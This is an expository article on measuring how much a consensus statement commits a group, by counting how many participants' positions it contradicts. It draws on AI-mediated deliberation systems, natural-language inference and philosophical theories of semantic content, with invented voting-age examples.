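# Testing which participants' positions a consensus statement rules out

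## What the test asks

A consensus statement is a text that a group's members are meant to endorse jointly. Committees and citizens' assemblies have long written them by hand, and since about 2022 researchers have also trained language models to write them from opinions that members type in. The usual measure of success is endorsement, meaning how many members accept the text or how highly they rank it. But members can endorse a text that avoids a dispute as readily as one that settles it, so a high score does not show that the group has agreed on anything in particular.

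The test counts how many of the positions put forward by participants the consensus statement contradicts. A statement that contradicts none of them resolves none of the group's disagreements. The test is based on an old idea in philosophy, that the content of a claim lies in what it rules out.

### How a language model arrives at a consensus statement

The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Up to five people each write a short paragraph giving their position on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and their reasons. A language model reads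 all the paragraphs and writes a batch of candidate statements. A second language model, the reward model, predicts from each person's paragraph how much that person would agree with each candidate. The system turns these predictions into one ranking per person and combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that elects the candidate that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one.

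The members themselves vote only on the finalists. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system samples 16 candidate statements, keeps the winner of the predicted vote, and does this four times. The members then rank the four winners, and the Schulze method again picks one. They write critiques of that statement, the system drafts revised statements in response, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised winner. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

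The system did well on endorsement. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, puts the share who preferred them at more than 56%. When the DeepMind team tested which components mattered, the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. Much of the selection therefore depends on inferred preferences, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also stresses. A newer system, *Habermolt* (2026), instead gives each participant an AI agent that can both write and rank candidate statements. The Schulze method then picks the winner, which is meant to be a shared position on which the group can act.

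### Why the winner may exclude nobody

None of these votes, predicted or real, measures what a candidate rules out. In an invented example, five people discuss the voting age. Two want to lower it to 16 for all elections, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants 16-year-olds to vote in local elections only. The candidates are one text for each view and a vague text about listening to the young. Everyone ranks their own text first and the vague text second. The vague text beats the texts for 16 and for 18 by three votes to two each, and the local-elections text by four to one. The Schulze method therefore elects the vague text, which was nobody's first choice and rules out none of the three views.

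The outcome depends on the make-up of the group. If three of the five want 16 and two want 18, the text for 16 wins every comparison, and the statement excludes the minority's position. Chooi and colleagues criticise the Schulze method because it lets even a slight majority override a minority in this way. They propose a different criterion, the proportional veto core, under which a coalition with 40% of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 60% of the alternatives to it. If the two who want 18 rank the text for 16 last, they prefer three of the four candidates (75%) to it and can block it. To block the vague text, the three who want 16, who form 60% of the group, would need to prefer more than 40% of the candidates to it, but they prefer only one in four. The vague text therefore survives, so in this example the rule that protects the minority better also selects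 the statement that settles less.

The models that predict endorsement may add a bias of their own. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice* (subtitled "The Next Generation"), observed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements more favourably. They corrected for this by asking for two scores from 1 to 6: agreement, and specificity, which measures how many details of the participant's own opinion appear in the statement. The final score is

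utility = agreement − c × (6 − specificity) / 5

with c set to 1 in their experiments. The penalty can therefore never exceed one point. A wholly generic statement with an agreement score of 6 would still finish at 5, ahead of a fully detailed one with an agreement score of 4.5. Specificity is also not the same as exclusion, since a statement can repeat many details of one person's opinion without contradicting anybody else's.

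Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's statements were informative in small groups, but they worry that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might lead to short, bland statements. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, list substantive outputs among the qualities of a good democratic process. Zaghouani finds that critics of AI mediation repeatedly complain that endorsement alone is not a sufficient measure. Counting the contradictions between a statement and participants' positions gives some evidence of whether people endorse it because it is ambiguous.

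### Two instructions to the model

Designers can also influence commitment through the prompt, the model's written instructions. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that produces a slate of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. The model writes each statement for a cluster of people, usually with similar views, and the prompt defines success by how satisfied the least satisfied of them is. The model is told to omit any aspect of the topic on which the users "fundamentally disagree", unless it can find wording that everybody would accept. The prompt also forbids phrases such as "Opinions vary about...", so a reader of the finished statement cannot see where the disagreement was.

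Fish and colleagues ran a pilot on abortion policy with 100 US residents in August 2024. One of the five statements on the slate supports legal abortion where the mother's life is in danger, and in cases of rape or incest within an early period. As they note, the statement takes no stance on whether abortion should be legal in other circumstances. But it contradicts the view that abortion should be illegal in all cases, which appears in a comparison slate from the same study.

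In the 2025 successor, Boehmer and colleagues use a very different prompt, which asks for a short, strong opinion with "a single, clear stance" and a very high level of detail. They also tell the model to avoid summary-style language and lists of viewpoints. This prompt, too, is about a group of people with similar opinions, so it offers little guidance on what a model would write for a whole group that is divided. Asking for a stance also doesn't guarantee one. In a test on drug reviews, the system's slate included the line "This birth control works, but the side effects can be frustrating!", which a satisfied user and a fairly unhappy one could both accept. Neither team reports how many participants' positions its statements contradict, so it is unclear which prompt yields more commitment.

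### Three labels for a pair of texts

Counting contradictions requires a way to label pairs of texts. Computational linguists have a standard task for this, called natural-language inference (NLI). The labeler takes one text, the premise, as given and chooses one of three labels for how a second text, the hypothesis, relates to it. Aboucaya, Balalau and colleagues (2024), who applied NLI to two French online citizen consultations, illustrate the labels with the premise that every permanent resident of the country should receive a universal income.

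- **Entailment.** The hypothesis follows from the premise. If every permanent resident should receive the income, then it should extend to non-citizens, because some permanent residents are not citizens.
- **Contradiction.** The two cannot both hold. The hypothesis that only French citizens should receive the income denies it to residents whom the premise includes.
- **Neutral.** The premise neither supports the hypothesis nor rules it out. The hypothesis that the income should equal the minimum wage is about the amount, whereas the premise is about who receives it.

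The order of the texts matters. If the first pair were reversed, the premise would be that the income should extend to non-citizens. This would not entail that every permanent resident should have it, so the label would change from entailment to neutral.

Aboucaya and colleagues compared pairs of citizens' proposals to group related ideas and keep readers from being overloaded with text. The exclusion test uses the same three labels, but one item in every pair is the consensus statement.

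### The test in four steps

1. Collect the positions that participants put forward, each as a single claim about what is the case or what someone should do. Together they form the pool.
2. Pair each position with the consensus statement, with the statement as the premise and the position as the hypothesis.
3. Label each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The judge can be a small model trained for the task (an NLI classifier), a general language model with a suitable prompt (an LLM judge), or a person.
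4. Count the contradictions. The result is the exclusion count, and dividing it by the number of positions in the pool gives the exclusion rate.

No published study appears to have carried out all four steps on a real deliberation. The following example uses invented texts on the voting age. The vague statement reads: "Young people deserve a say in the decisions that shape their future, and Parliament should weigh any change to the voting age with care." The definite statement reads: "Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 for every election, national and local."

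| Position in the pool | Vague statement | Definite statement |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 for national elections. | Neutral | Entailment |
| The voting age should stay at 18 for all elections. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Sixteen-year-olds should vote in local elections only. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Most sixteen-year-olds know too little about politics. | Neutral | Neutral |
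| Schools should teach every pupil how elections work. | Neutral | Neutral |
| **Exclusion count** | **0 of 5** | **2 of 5** |

The vague statement has an exclusion rate of zero, compared with 40% for the definite one. The vague statement also doesn't entail any of the positions. People who want to keep the voting age at 18 and people who want to lower it can both sign the statement.

A small difference in wording can change the label. The definite statement contradicts the third position because the position includes the word "only". Without that word, the position would be that 16-year-olds should vote in local elections, which the statement entails.

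### Exclusion, omission and disapproval

The two neutral labels in the last column apply to different situations. The definite statement leaves out the position on schools. It does not mention civic education, but a person can accept both the statement and the position without inconsistency. The position's author may fairly complain about the statement's coverage.

The participant who wrote the fourth position, that most 16-year-olds know too little about politics, probably dislikes the definite statement. The pair is still neutral, because a person can believe that many young people are ill-informed and also hold that they should have the vote. Exclusion is a relation between the two texts and doesn't depend on whether the participant approves of the statement. The person who wanted votes at 16 in local elections only might even endorse the definite statement as better than no change, although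 it contradicts what they wrote. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often updated their views after deliberating, so some may come to endorse a text that conflicts with their first opinion.

Existing measures tend to capture omission or disapproval, or to mix them with contradiction. Zaghouani's proposed coverage score measures how similar the closest clause of a statement is to the contributions in each cluster of opinion, and his erasure score penalises a statement that has no clause close to an important critique. Neither score can replace an exclusion count, because contradictory positions can score as similar. "Keep the voting age at 18" and "lower the voting age to 16", for example, share a subject and half of their words. Fish and colleagues asked participants how well a statement captured their viewpoint, on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally".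 A low rating might mean that the statement contradicts the participant's view or that it omits what they care about, which is one reason to ask for a written explanation of each rating, as the team did.

Boehmer and colleagues come closest to separating exclusion from omission in an automated judgment. Their agreement prompt merges the two, giving the lowest score to a statement that "contradicts or is irrelevant to" the user's opinion. But in a longer prompt, which they used to evaluate finished slates, the model first identifies which parts of the opinion the statement fails to address, then separately identifies which parts it contradicts. The model finally combines both answers into a single score. An exclusion count would use only the answer about contradiction.

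## Why ruling positions out can measure commitment

Counting the positions a statement contradicts is a sensible way to measure its commitment only if a text's content consists of what it rules out. Two mid-twentieth-century works argue for this view, one about scientific theories and the other about sentences in general. Their arguments mostly apply to consensus statements, but so do some of their problems.

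### Popper on what a theory forbids

In *Science*, a 1953 lecture in Cambridge, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) traces the idea to his student years in Vienna. Admirers of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler told him that clinical experience constantly confirmed their psychological theories. Popper came to think this was a weakness. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who sacrifices his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation, while an Adlerian could explain both by feelings of inferiority. Every behaviour Popper could think of fitted both theories.

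Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight, so that stars near the sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. Finding no such shift in 1919 would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a good theory is a prohibition: "The more a theory forbids, the better it is." In a later passage, quoted in *Subjective Information Measure and Rate Fidelity Theory* (Lu, 2007), he prefers the theory that tells us more, which he equates with the theory that has more content and can be tested more severely.

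The vague statement on the voting age resembles what Popper calls the soothsayer's trick of making predictions so vague that they can hardly fail. If the statement says Parliament should "weigh any change to the voting age with care", a signatory can later claim that Parliament did what the group wanted, whether it lowered the age or left it alone. Popper also warned that supporters can rescue a theory by reinterpreting it after the event, so he wanted investigators to specify beforehand which observations would refute it. Whoever runs the exclusion test should likewise decide what counts as a contradiction before labelling any pairs.

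Popper gave theories credit only for risky predictions, where people who did not know the theory would have expected something else. Before Einstein, for example, everybody would have expected the stars to stay in place. By analogy, a group commits itself more clearly when its statement rules out something a member wanted than when it rules out something nobody had thought of. This is a reason to test statements against participants' positions instead of every conceivable alternative.

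Popper thought it better for a theory to forbid more because observers could then try to refute it, and a theory that survived would have earned some support. The analogy with consensus statements is limited because observation can't test in the same way whether Parliament should lower the voting age. A statement that excludes more positions also gives more members a reason to reject it. A higher count of excluded positions therefore indicates more commitment, but not necessarily a better statement.

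### Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of content

Popper's lecture gives no way to calculate how much a theory forbids, but the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already proposed one for sentences in a simple formal language. Their *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952) uses the example of a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. That gives six yes-or-no facts, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible complete descriptions of the community. The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" is true in four of them, because it leaves open the third person's sex and age, and it excludes the other 60.

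Carnap and Bar-Hillel identify the content of a sentence with what it excludes, in line with the old maxim *omnis determinatio est negatio* (every determination is a negation). To get a number, they give each complete description a positive weight, so that the weights add up to one. If m(s) is the total weight of the descriptions in which the sentence s is true, then its content is

cont(s) = 1 − m(s)

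If all 64 descriptions weigh the same, the census sentence has a content of 60/64, or about 0.94.

The same calculation works for policy if each complete description is a package of answers about what should be done. In an invented example, a group discusses whether Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 and whether it should make voting compulsory. The two questions give four packages, each with a weight of 1/4.

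| Statement | Packages it allows | cont |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the age and make voting compulsory. | 1 of 4 | 3/4 |
| Lower the age. | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |
| Lower the age or make voting compulsory, or both. | 3 of 4 | 1/4 |
| Lower the age or do not lower it. | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Lower the age and do not lower it. | 0 of 4 | 1 |

Each of the first three statements entails the one below it and has more content. Different weights would change the numbers but not this order, because each statement allows every package the one above it allows and at least one more.

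The sizes of the gaps mean less than the order. Carnap and Bar-Hillel noticed that when someone receives a series of unrelated sentences, each settling one yes-or-no question, the first adds 1/2 to cont, the next 1/4 and the next 1/8. They found this hard to accept, since every sentence settles one question. They therefore defined a second measure,

inf(s) = log₂ [1 / (1 − cont(s))]

on which every such sentence adds exactly one unit. The two measures always rank statements in the same order, but they disagree about how far apart the statements are. In the table, the statement that settles both questions has three times the content of the "or both" statement on the first measure and nearly five times on the second. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people have at least two different notions of an amount of information. Numbers of this sort are therefore better evidence that one statement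 has more content than another than that it has twice as much.

### From packages to participants' positions

Computing cont in a real deliberation would require listing every question that a statement might bear on and weighting every combination of answers. The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no question, so 20 questions produce more than a million. Carnap and Bar-Hillel described their formal languages as very simple and expected their results to be of limited value for more complex ones.

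The exclusion rate, the share of positions in the pool that a statement contradicts, is a finite version of the same idea, with positions in place of the packages. If the pool contained each of the four packages once, the exclusion rate would equal cont. But participants tend to make single claims, not complete packages. Suppose the pool consists of four claims: lower the age, keep it at 18, make voting compulsory, and keep voting voluntary. The statement that settles both questions contradicts two of the four, and "lower the age" contradicts one. The "or both" statement rules out only the combination of a voting age of 18 and voluntary voting, so it contradicts none of the four and its exclusion rate is zero, even though it has some content.

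Two properties of cont still hold after the change. The first is that if S′ is stronger than S, meaning that S′ entails S, then the true count of S′ is never lower than that of S.

1. Take any position p that S contradicts. There is no possible case in which S and p are both true.
2. Since S′ entails S, every case in which S′ is true is also one in which S is true.
3. So there is no case in which S′ and p are both true, and S′ contradicts p as well.

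S′ therefore contradicts every position that S contradicts, and perhaps others. For example, "Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 for local elections" contradicts one of the five positions in the earlier pool, that the age should stay at 18 for all elections. Extending it to national elections gives the definite statement, which also contradicts the position that 16-year-olds should vote in local elections only, so the count rises from one to two. If a judge's labels give the stronger text a lower count, at least one label must be wrong.

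The other property is that a tautology scores zero. A tautology, such as "Parliament should either lower the voting age or not lower it", is true in every possible case. If every position in the pool is consistent, each is true in at least one case, and the tautology is true in that case too, so it rules out none of them.

Exclusion counts also lack a third property of cont. The content of two sentences together is never more than the sum of their separate contents, but two sentences together can exclude more positions than the sum of their separate counts. Suppose a statement consists of the sentences "Parliament should lower the voting age or make voting compulsory, or both" and "The voting age should stay at 18." In the pool of four claims, the first sentence contradicts nothing and the second contradicts only the call to lower the age. Together they entail that voting should be compulsory,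 so the whole statement also contradicts the claim that it should remain voluntary. A judge who labels each sentence separately and adds up the counts would miss this second contradiction.

### Statements that contradict themselves

The last row of the table shows a problem. "Lower the age and do not lower it" has the highest possible content because it is true in none of the packages, and it has an exclusion rate of 100% because it cannot be true together with any position. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result for their own measure and described a self-contradictory sentence as "too informative to be true". They were measuring how much a sentence asserts, whether or not it is true.

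The philosopher Luciano Floridi named this the Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*. He points out that on the classic measure, "a triangle has four sides" has more content than "the earth has only one moon". Earlier writers had dealt with contradictions by giving them all an infinite value, giving them all a value of zero, or leaving them out. Floridi thought the underlying problem was that the theory ignores whether a message is true. He proposed that only true content counts as information, and that informativeness should be measured by how far a message departs from the actual situation. If nine people are in a library, "there are ten people in the library" is false but close, whereas "there is someone in the library" is true but gives little information.

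Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, sets out the formula that Floridi arrived at:

informativeness = 1 − d²

Here d is the message's distance from the actual situation, on a scale from −1 to +1. For a false message, d is negative, and its size is the share of the message's parts that are false. For a true message, d is positive and grows with the number of situations in which the message would also be true. Floridi meant contradictions to have a d of −1 and tautologies a d of +1, so that both would score zero.

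Coghill argues that the formula fails to give contradictions zero informativeness. In "x and not x", one part must be true, so the distance is −1/2 and the informativeness is 3/4. A consistent message with only false parts gets a distance of −1, the value that Floridi had reserved for contradictions. Coghill proposes a different measure that gives contradictions and tautologies zero, but it also gives any message and its negation the same score. The full truth about a situation and its denial both score 1. He defends this with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Somebody who knows which is which can learn as much from the liar as from the truth-teller. This defence works only if the listener can reliably work out the true answer from the false one.

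Other critics doubt that the theory needed to change. In *Information and veridicality*, Fresco and Michael deny that information must be true for the concept to help explain human cognition. They also argue that the paradox looks like a paradox only under certain assumptions, such as that "information" and "informativeness" mean the same thing. De Medeiros (2026) re-examines Floridi's theory and the objections to it in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*.

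Floridi's solution is a poor fit for consensus statements, whether or not it is right about information in general, because it needs an actual situation from which to measure distance. When a group disagrees about whether Parliament should lower the voting age, there is no agreed fact to measure from. A simpler remedy is to check each statement for consistency first and leave out any that fail, much as some of the earlier writers did.

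This check is useful because a drafter who wants to please both sides may well contradict themselves. An invented statement might read: "Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 for every election. The voting age for national elections should stay at 18." By strict logic, it contradicts all five positions in the earlier pool, even the one about teaching pupils how elections work. A judge who looks for a clash with either sentence would count the three positions on what the voting age should be. Either way, the contradictory statement scores higher than the definite one, which contradicts two. Without a consistency check, a model that drafts statements to maximise the count could raise its score by contradicting itself.

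### Definite statements that score zero

The count can also understate how much a statement commits to. Here is another invented statement: "Every polling station should open at 6 a.m., close at 11 p.m. and have a ramp at the main entrance." It is much more detailed than the vague text about listening to the young, and a council that accepted it would have to reject many alternatives. But none of the five positions in the pool is about opening hours or ramps, so the statement scores zero, just as the vague text does. Adding the same sentence to the definite statement would leave that statement's count at two. One remedy is to add reference positions to the pool, meaning positions that no participant wrote but that somebody could reasonably hold.

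A statement can also score zero because the whole group agrees with it. Suppose every position in a pool supports a voting age of 16 in national elections, local elections or both, and none limits the change to one type. The definite statement, which would lower the age for every election, contradicts none of them. Yet it commits the group to a particular policy, and anyone who accepts it must reject keeping the age at 18.

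Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory helps to explain this result. Besides the content of a sentence taken alone, they define how much content it adds to what a receiver already knows. If i is the existing knowledge and j the new sentence, then

cont(j, given i) = cont(i and j) − cont(i)

This is zero whenever i entails j. The sentence "lower the age" has a content of 1/2 on its own, but it adds nothing for somebody who already believes that Parliament should lower the age and make voting compulsory. The exclusion count likewise depends on what is common ground. It includes only commitments that conflict with something a participant wrote, so it leaves out those that everyone had made before the discussion. A statement of such shared commitments may still be valuable, for instance if members did not know they agreed.

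The other NLI labels help separate some of these cases. In the like-minded pool, the definite statement entails every position, whereas the vague statement entails none. If a statement rules out no positions but entails many, that therefore suggests agreement rather than vagueness. The vague statement and the one about polling stations are both neutral towards every position in the divided pool, so the labels do not distinguish them. Somebody has to read the two statements or test them against further positions to tell them apart.

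### How the score depends on the pool

The exclusion rate depends on the pool as well as the statement, since a definite statement can score two in one pool and zero in another. In another invented example, two groups have ten positions each. Group A disagrees mainly about the voting age. Four of its positions are that the age should stay at 18 for all elections, two that 16-year-olds should be able to vote in local elections only, three that the age should be lowered for every election, and one that voting should stay voluntary. Group B agrees more about the voting age but is divided over compulsory voting. Four of its positions are that the age should be lowered for every election, one that it should stay at 18, four that voting should stay voluntary, and one that voting should be compulsory.

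| Statement | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the voting age to 16 for every election. | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Make voting compulsory. | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lower the voting age to 16 for every election and make voting compulsory. | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The statement about the voting age scores 60% in one group and 10% in the other, although its meaning has not changed. It excludes more than the statement on compulsory voting does in Group A, but less in Group B. Their order can change because neither statement entails the other.

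The third statement entails both of the others, so by the proof above it cannot score lower than either of them in any pool. An analyst who finds that one draft entails another can therefore tell, without collecting any positions, which draft commits its signatories to more. The analyst still needs the pool to find out whether the extra commitment concerns anything the group disputes.

### Which conclusions a count supports

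An analyst can validly compare consistent statements on the same pool of positions. If one draft contradicts seven positions and another contradicts one, the first rules out more of what the group put forward. This holds even if neither draft entails the other, but the conclusion then applies only to this pool. If one statement scores 50% in one deliberation and another scores 30% in a different deliberation, comparing them is not valid because the difference may come from the groups.

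A single rate also doesn't measure an absolute level of commitment. Group A's 60% does not mean that its statement is 60% committed, or twice as committed as one that scores 30%. No general threshold shows that a statement commits a group to enough. The rate would change if more supporters of votes at 16 had turned up, even if the group adopted the same text.

A single count is still enough to answer some yes-or-no questions. A consistent statement that contradicts even one position is not empty, because nobody can consistently accept both. A definite statement can also score zero, so a zero does not show that a statement is empty. But if some positions in the pool contradict each other, a zero does show that the statement leaves those disputes open.

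## Preparing the pool of positions

The exclusion rate depends on which positions go into the pool, and people seldom write their opinions as lists of single claims. In 2019 France held the Grand Débat National, a national consultation whose online questionnaires ended by asking whether people had anything to add. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,231 of the replies. None was longer than 600 characters, yet some made as many as eleven separate points. Anyone who runs the exclusion test on such texts must first turn them into positions, and how they do so can change the count considerably.

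### Whole paragraphs as test units

The simplest pool would contain each participant's text as written, but then a single label has to cover the whole text. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in DocNLI, a dataset that extended NLI from sentences to documents. Each DocNLI label records whether the whole premise entails the whole hypothesis, so one small conflict can produce the label "not entailment" even if the premise supports nearly everything else in the hypothesis.

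Canby and colleagues' solution is to add a question that specifies what to compare. "Jack is working in the park" contradicts "Jack is sleeping in the park" about what Jack is doing, but the two sentences agree about where he is. To test the question's effect, they gave five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, pairs of texts with and without it. One dataset paired Wikipedia biographies with biographies written by language models and had an average of 28 questions per pair. The two biographies of the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, agree on his profession but give different birth dates. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models averaged 80% accuracy with the question and 59% without it, where guessing would score 50%. The gap was smaller (65% against 58%) for pairs of texts that each answered a single yes-or-no question, since those texts already had one clear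 point of comparison. None of these texts came from a deliberation, but participants' paragraphs also mix agreement and disagreement.

In the exclusion test, labelling a whole paragraph as a contradiction is logically correct if the statement conflicts with any part of it. But the label doesn't show whether that part is a side remark or the writer's main demand. Longer texts are also more likely to conflict with the statement because they usually make more claims. If each claim independently had a 20% chance of contradicting the statement, a text with ten claims would have an 89% chance of contradicting it at least once.

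An analyst could keep the paragraphs whole and add questions, as Canby and colleagues did, but someone would have to write the questions. Splitting each paragraph into claims has much the same effect, because each claim specifies what to compare. Canby and colleagues see this in ContractNLI, a dataset that tests hypotheses against whole contracts, where the hypothesis determines which parts of the contract are relevant. The consensus statement can stay whole, as the contracts do, and it should, because its sentences can together rule out a position that none of them rules out alone.

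Splitting has its own risk, because the pieces can lose their context. Canby and colleagues also had the models answer the question from each text separately and then compare only the two answers. Asked who won a race, a model might answer "the only girl in the class" from one text and "Charlotte" from the other, and the answers alone don't show whether these are the same person. On the biographies, this method averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 80% when the models saw the full texts.

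### From one opinion to five positions

In an invented example, the organisers ask whether Parliament should lower the voting age to 16, and a teacher replies:

> Not yet. I teach 16-year-olds and half of them can't name their MP. I wouldn't trust them with a general election. The council is different because they use the buses and the parks, so they should be able to vote for it. If schools taught politics properly, I might change my mind about Parliament. And we should vote on Sundays.

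Lequeu and colleagues' procedure is one way to begin. They first divide a contribution into units that each deal with one topic, which here would be the voting age and the day of the vote. Within each unit, they mark proposals for action, observations or feelings, and reasons. Finally, they rewrite the unit so that it makes sense without the rest of the contribution. A unit can contain several proposals, so for the exclusion test it must be split further into single claims.

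A reader can't understand "Not yet" without the question, or tell from "let them vote for it" who should vote or for what. The analyst has to restore this missing context. "Not yet" and "I wouldn't trust them with a general election" express the same position, so the analyst merges them into one claim.

The sentence about schools limits the teacher's objection to the time before schools teach politics properly, and it implies that they do not do so now. Claims that depend on each other in this way should stay in one position. If the analyst drops the condition and writes "The voting age for general elections should stay at 18", the position will appear to contradict a statement that Parliament should lower the age once schools teach politics properly, although the teacher's actual words are compatible with that statement. If the analyst instead lists "Schools do not teach politics properly"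 and "Until schools teach politics properly, the voting age for general elections should stay at 18" as separate positions, then on a strict reading a call to lower the age now contradicts neither of them alone, although it contradicts the two together.

The teacher said only that they "might" change their mind, so the analyst should not add a position that Parliament should lower the age once schools improve. The analyst can then compare the five positions with the earlier definite statement that Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 for every election, national and local.

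| Position | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Schools do not yet teach politics properly, and until they do, the voting age for general elections should stay at 18. | Proposal | Contradiction |
| Sixteen-year-olds should be able to vote in council elections. | Proposal | Entailment |
| Elections should take place on Sundays. | Proposal | Neutral |
| Half of the 16-year-olds in one teacher's classes cannot name their MP. | Reason | Neutral |
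| Sixteen-year-olds use council services such as buses and parks. | Reason | Neutral |

If the paragraph were left whole, it would count as a single position, which the statement contradicts. After the split, the statement contradicts one of five positions, and the table also shows that the statement includes what the teacher wanted on council elections.

The analyst must decide whether reasons belong in the pool. A statement that makes factual claims can contradict a reason, but many statements only recommend action, and then reasons mostly enlarge the denominator. If reasons are left out, the teacher's rate rises from 20% to 33%. In the Grand Débat replies, 58% of the marked passages were proposals, and the rest were split almost equally between reasons and observations. It therefore helps to tag each position by type and report a separate rate for proposals.

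Human annotators can make this distinction fairly consistently. Lequeu and colleagues hired five graduate students in political science and had some replies annotated twice. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the students scored 0.80 for proposals, 0.61 for reasons and 0.52 for observations. They often confused the last two, since an observation such as "every country has its own history and customs" can also serve as a reason. Agreement on where a unit begins and ends was about 0.7 if half of the words had to overlap, but about 0.4 if the boundaries had to match exactly. Two people who split the same texts will therefore often produce somewhat different pools, so it is worth having both prepare a sample and checking whether the exclusion rate changes.

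### Errors when a language model rewrites the claims

Rewriting by hand is slow, so Lequeu and colleagues had language models draft the self-contained versions and asked the students to correct them. In the last part of the project, the students had to work from the first draft, even if it was poor, and they changed 27% of the drafts. In 72 of the 100 changed drafts that the team examined, the model had added an analysis or conclusion that the citizen had not written, against the instructions in the prompt. For example, one citizen wanted to reduce the operating costs, benefits and number of elected officials, and the model added that this would save significant public money. A consensus statement might include the claim that cutting the number of officials would save little money. This would contradict the model's addition, but not the citizen's proposal.

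Omissions can also change how many positions a statement rules out. Another citizen wanted an open-source browser, search engine and email service to compete with the internet giants, and wanted all European universities to work on the project. The model left out the universities when it shortened the proposal. A statement that private companies alone should build such a browser would conflict with the original proposal but not with the shortened one.

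The proof about stronger statements also works for positions. If the rewritten position entails the original, it conflicts with every statement that the original conflicts with, and possibly with others. Adding claims to a position can therefore create false exclusions, and leaving out details can hide real ones. Leaving out an "if" or "perhaps" makes the position stronger, so it can also create false exclusions.

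Fine-tuning on the corrected texts reduced the additions. Lequeu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B, a small model that can run locally, and found added analysis in 2% of its rewrites, compared with 19% for the much larger GPT-4.1. Misunderstandings remained in 12% of its rewrites, mostly because the model had oversimplified the text. Anyone preparing a pool with such a model should therefore check the rewrites against the originals, especially for words such as "if", "only", "unless" and "perhaps".

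The team argues that rewriting also makes the analysis fairer. How clearly people write is related to their socioeconomic status, and a common style helps later tools treat everyone's contributions alike. They acknowledge that rewriting can remove nuance and the writer's own voice. In their tests, rewritten texts formed tighter clusters than the original passages. The average silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when clusters are more distinct, rose from 0.46 to 0.59. This result is about grouping similar texts, so it doesn't show that rewriting makes contradictions easier to detect.

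### Merging duplicates

Large consultations produce many contributions that repeat each other. In their survey *Natural Language Processing to Enhance Deliberation in Political Online Discussions*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that participants who face too many posts tend to add their own ideas without noticing that others have already proposed them. They found little recent work on recognising such duplicates in online participation, although researchers have studied paraphrase identification more generally.

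For the exclusion test, two positions are duplicates if each entails the other, because any statement that contradicts one then also contradicts the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough. "The voting age should stay at 18 for all elections" entails "The voting age should stay at 18 for general elections", but a statement that 16-year-olds should vote in council elections contradicts only the first. The analyst should restore the context before merging duplicates, since "Not yet" can mean different things in reply to different questions. The analyst should also record how many people expressed each merged position.

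The closest attempt to do this with real civic text is *Finding Conflicts of Opinion in Citizen Participation Platforms*, by Aboucaya, Balalau and colleagues (2024). They studied two French consultations, République Numérique (on a digital policy bill) and Revenu Universel d'Activité (on a universal activity income). Their models labeled pairs of proposals, which were often several sentences long. The team then combined the entailment labels with a network clustering method to group related ideas.

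A second application used the labels to recommend proposals that would give a user a different perspective. Compared with a method based on similarity of meaning, this approach identified new relevant views for 76% of the proposals tested. That figure measures how useful the recommendations are, not how often the contradiction labels are correct. It does suggest that similarity alone is a poor guide to which proposals are relevant to each other, so an analyst who compares only similar pairs to save time may miss conflicts.

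### Claims, opinions, participants or clusters

Once the claims are ready, the analyst has to choose what to count. Suppose ten people discuss the voting age. One writes four posts containing eleven claims. Eight are for keeping the age at 18, each for a different kind of election, and three are about teaching politics in schools. The other nine people write one claim each. Four want to keep the age at 18 for all elections and say so in different words. Two make different proposals for lowering it, and three make different proposals about teaching politics.

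The table shows the exclusion rate of the statement "Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 for every election", with and without the prolific writer. Each post counts as one opinion. An opinion, participant or cluster is excluded if the statement contradicts at least one of its claims.

| Unit | With the prolific writer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claims as written | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
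| Distinct claims | 9 of 17 (53%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Opinions | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Participants | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Clusters of like positions | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

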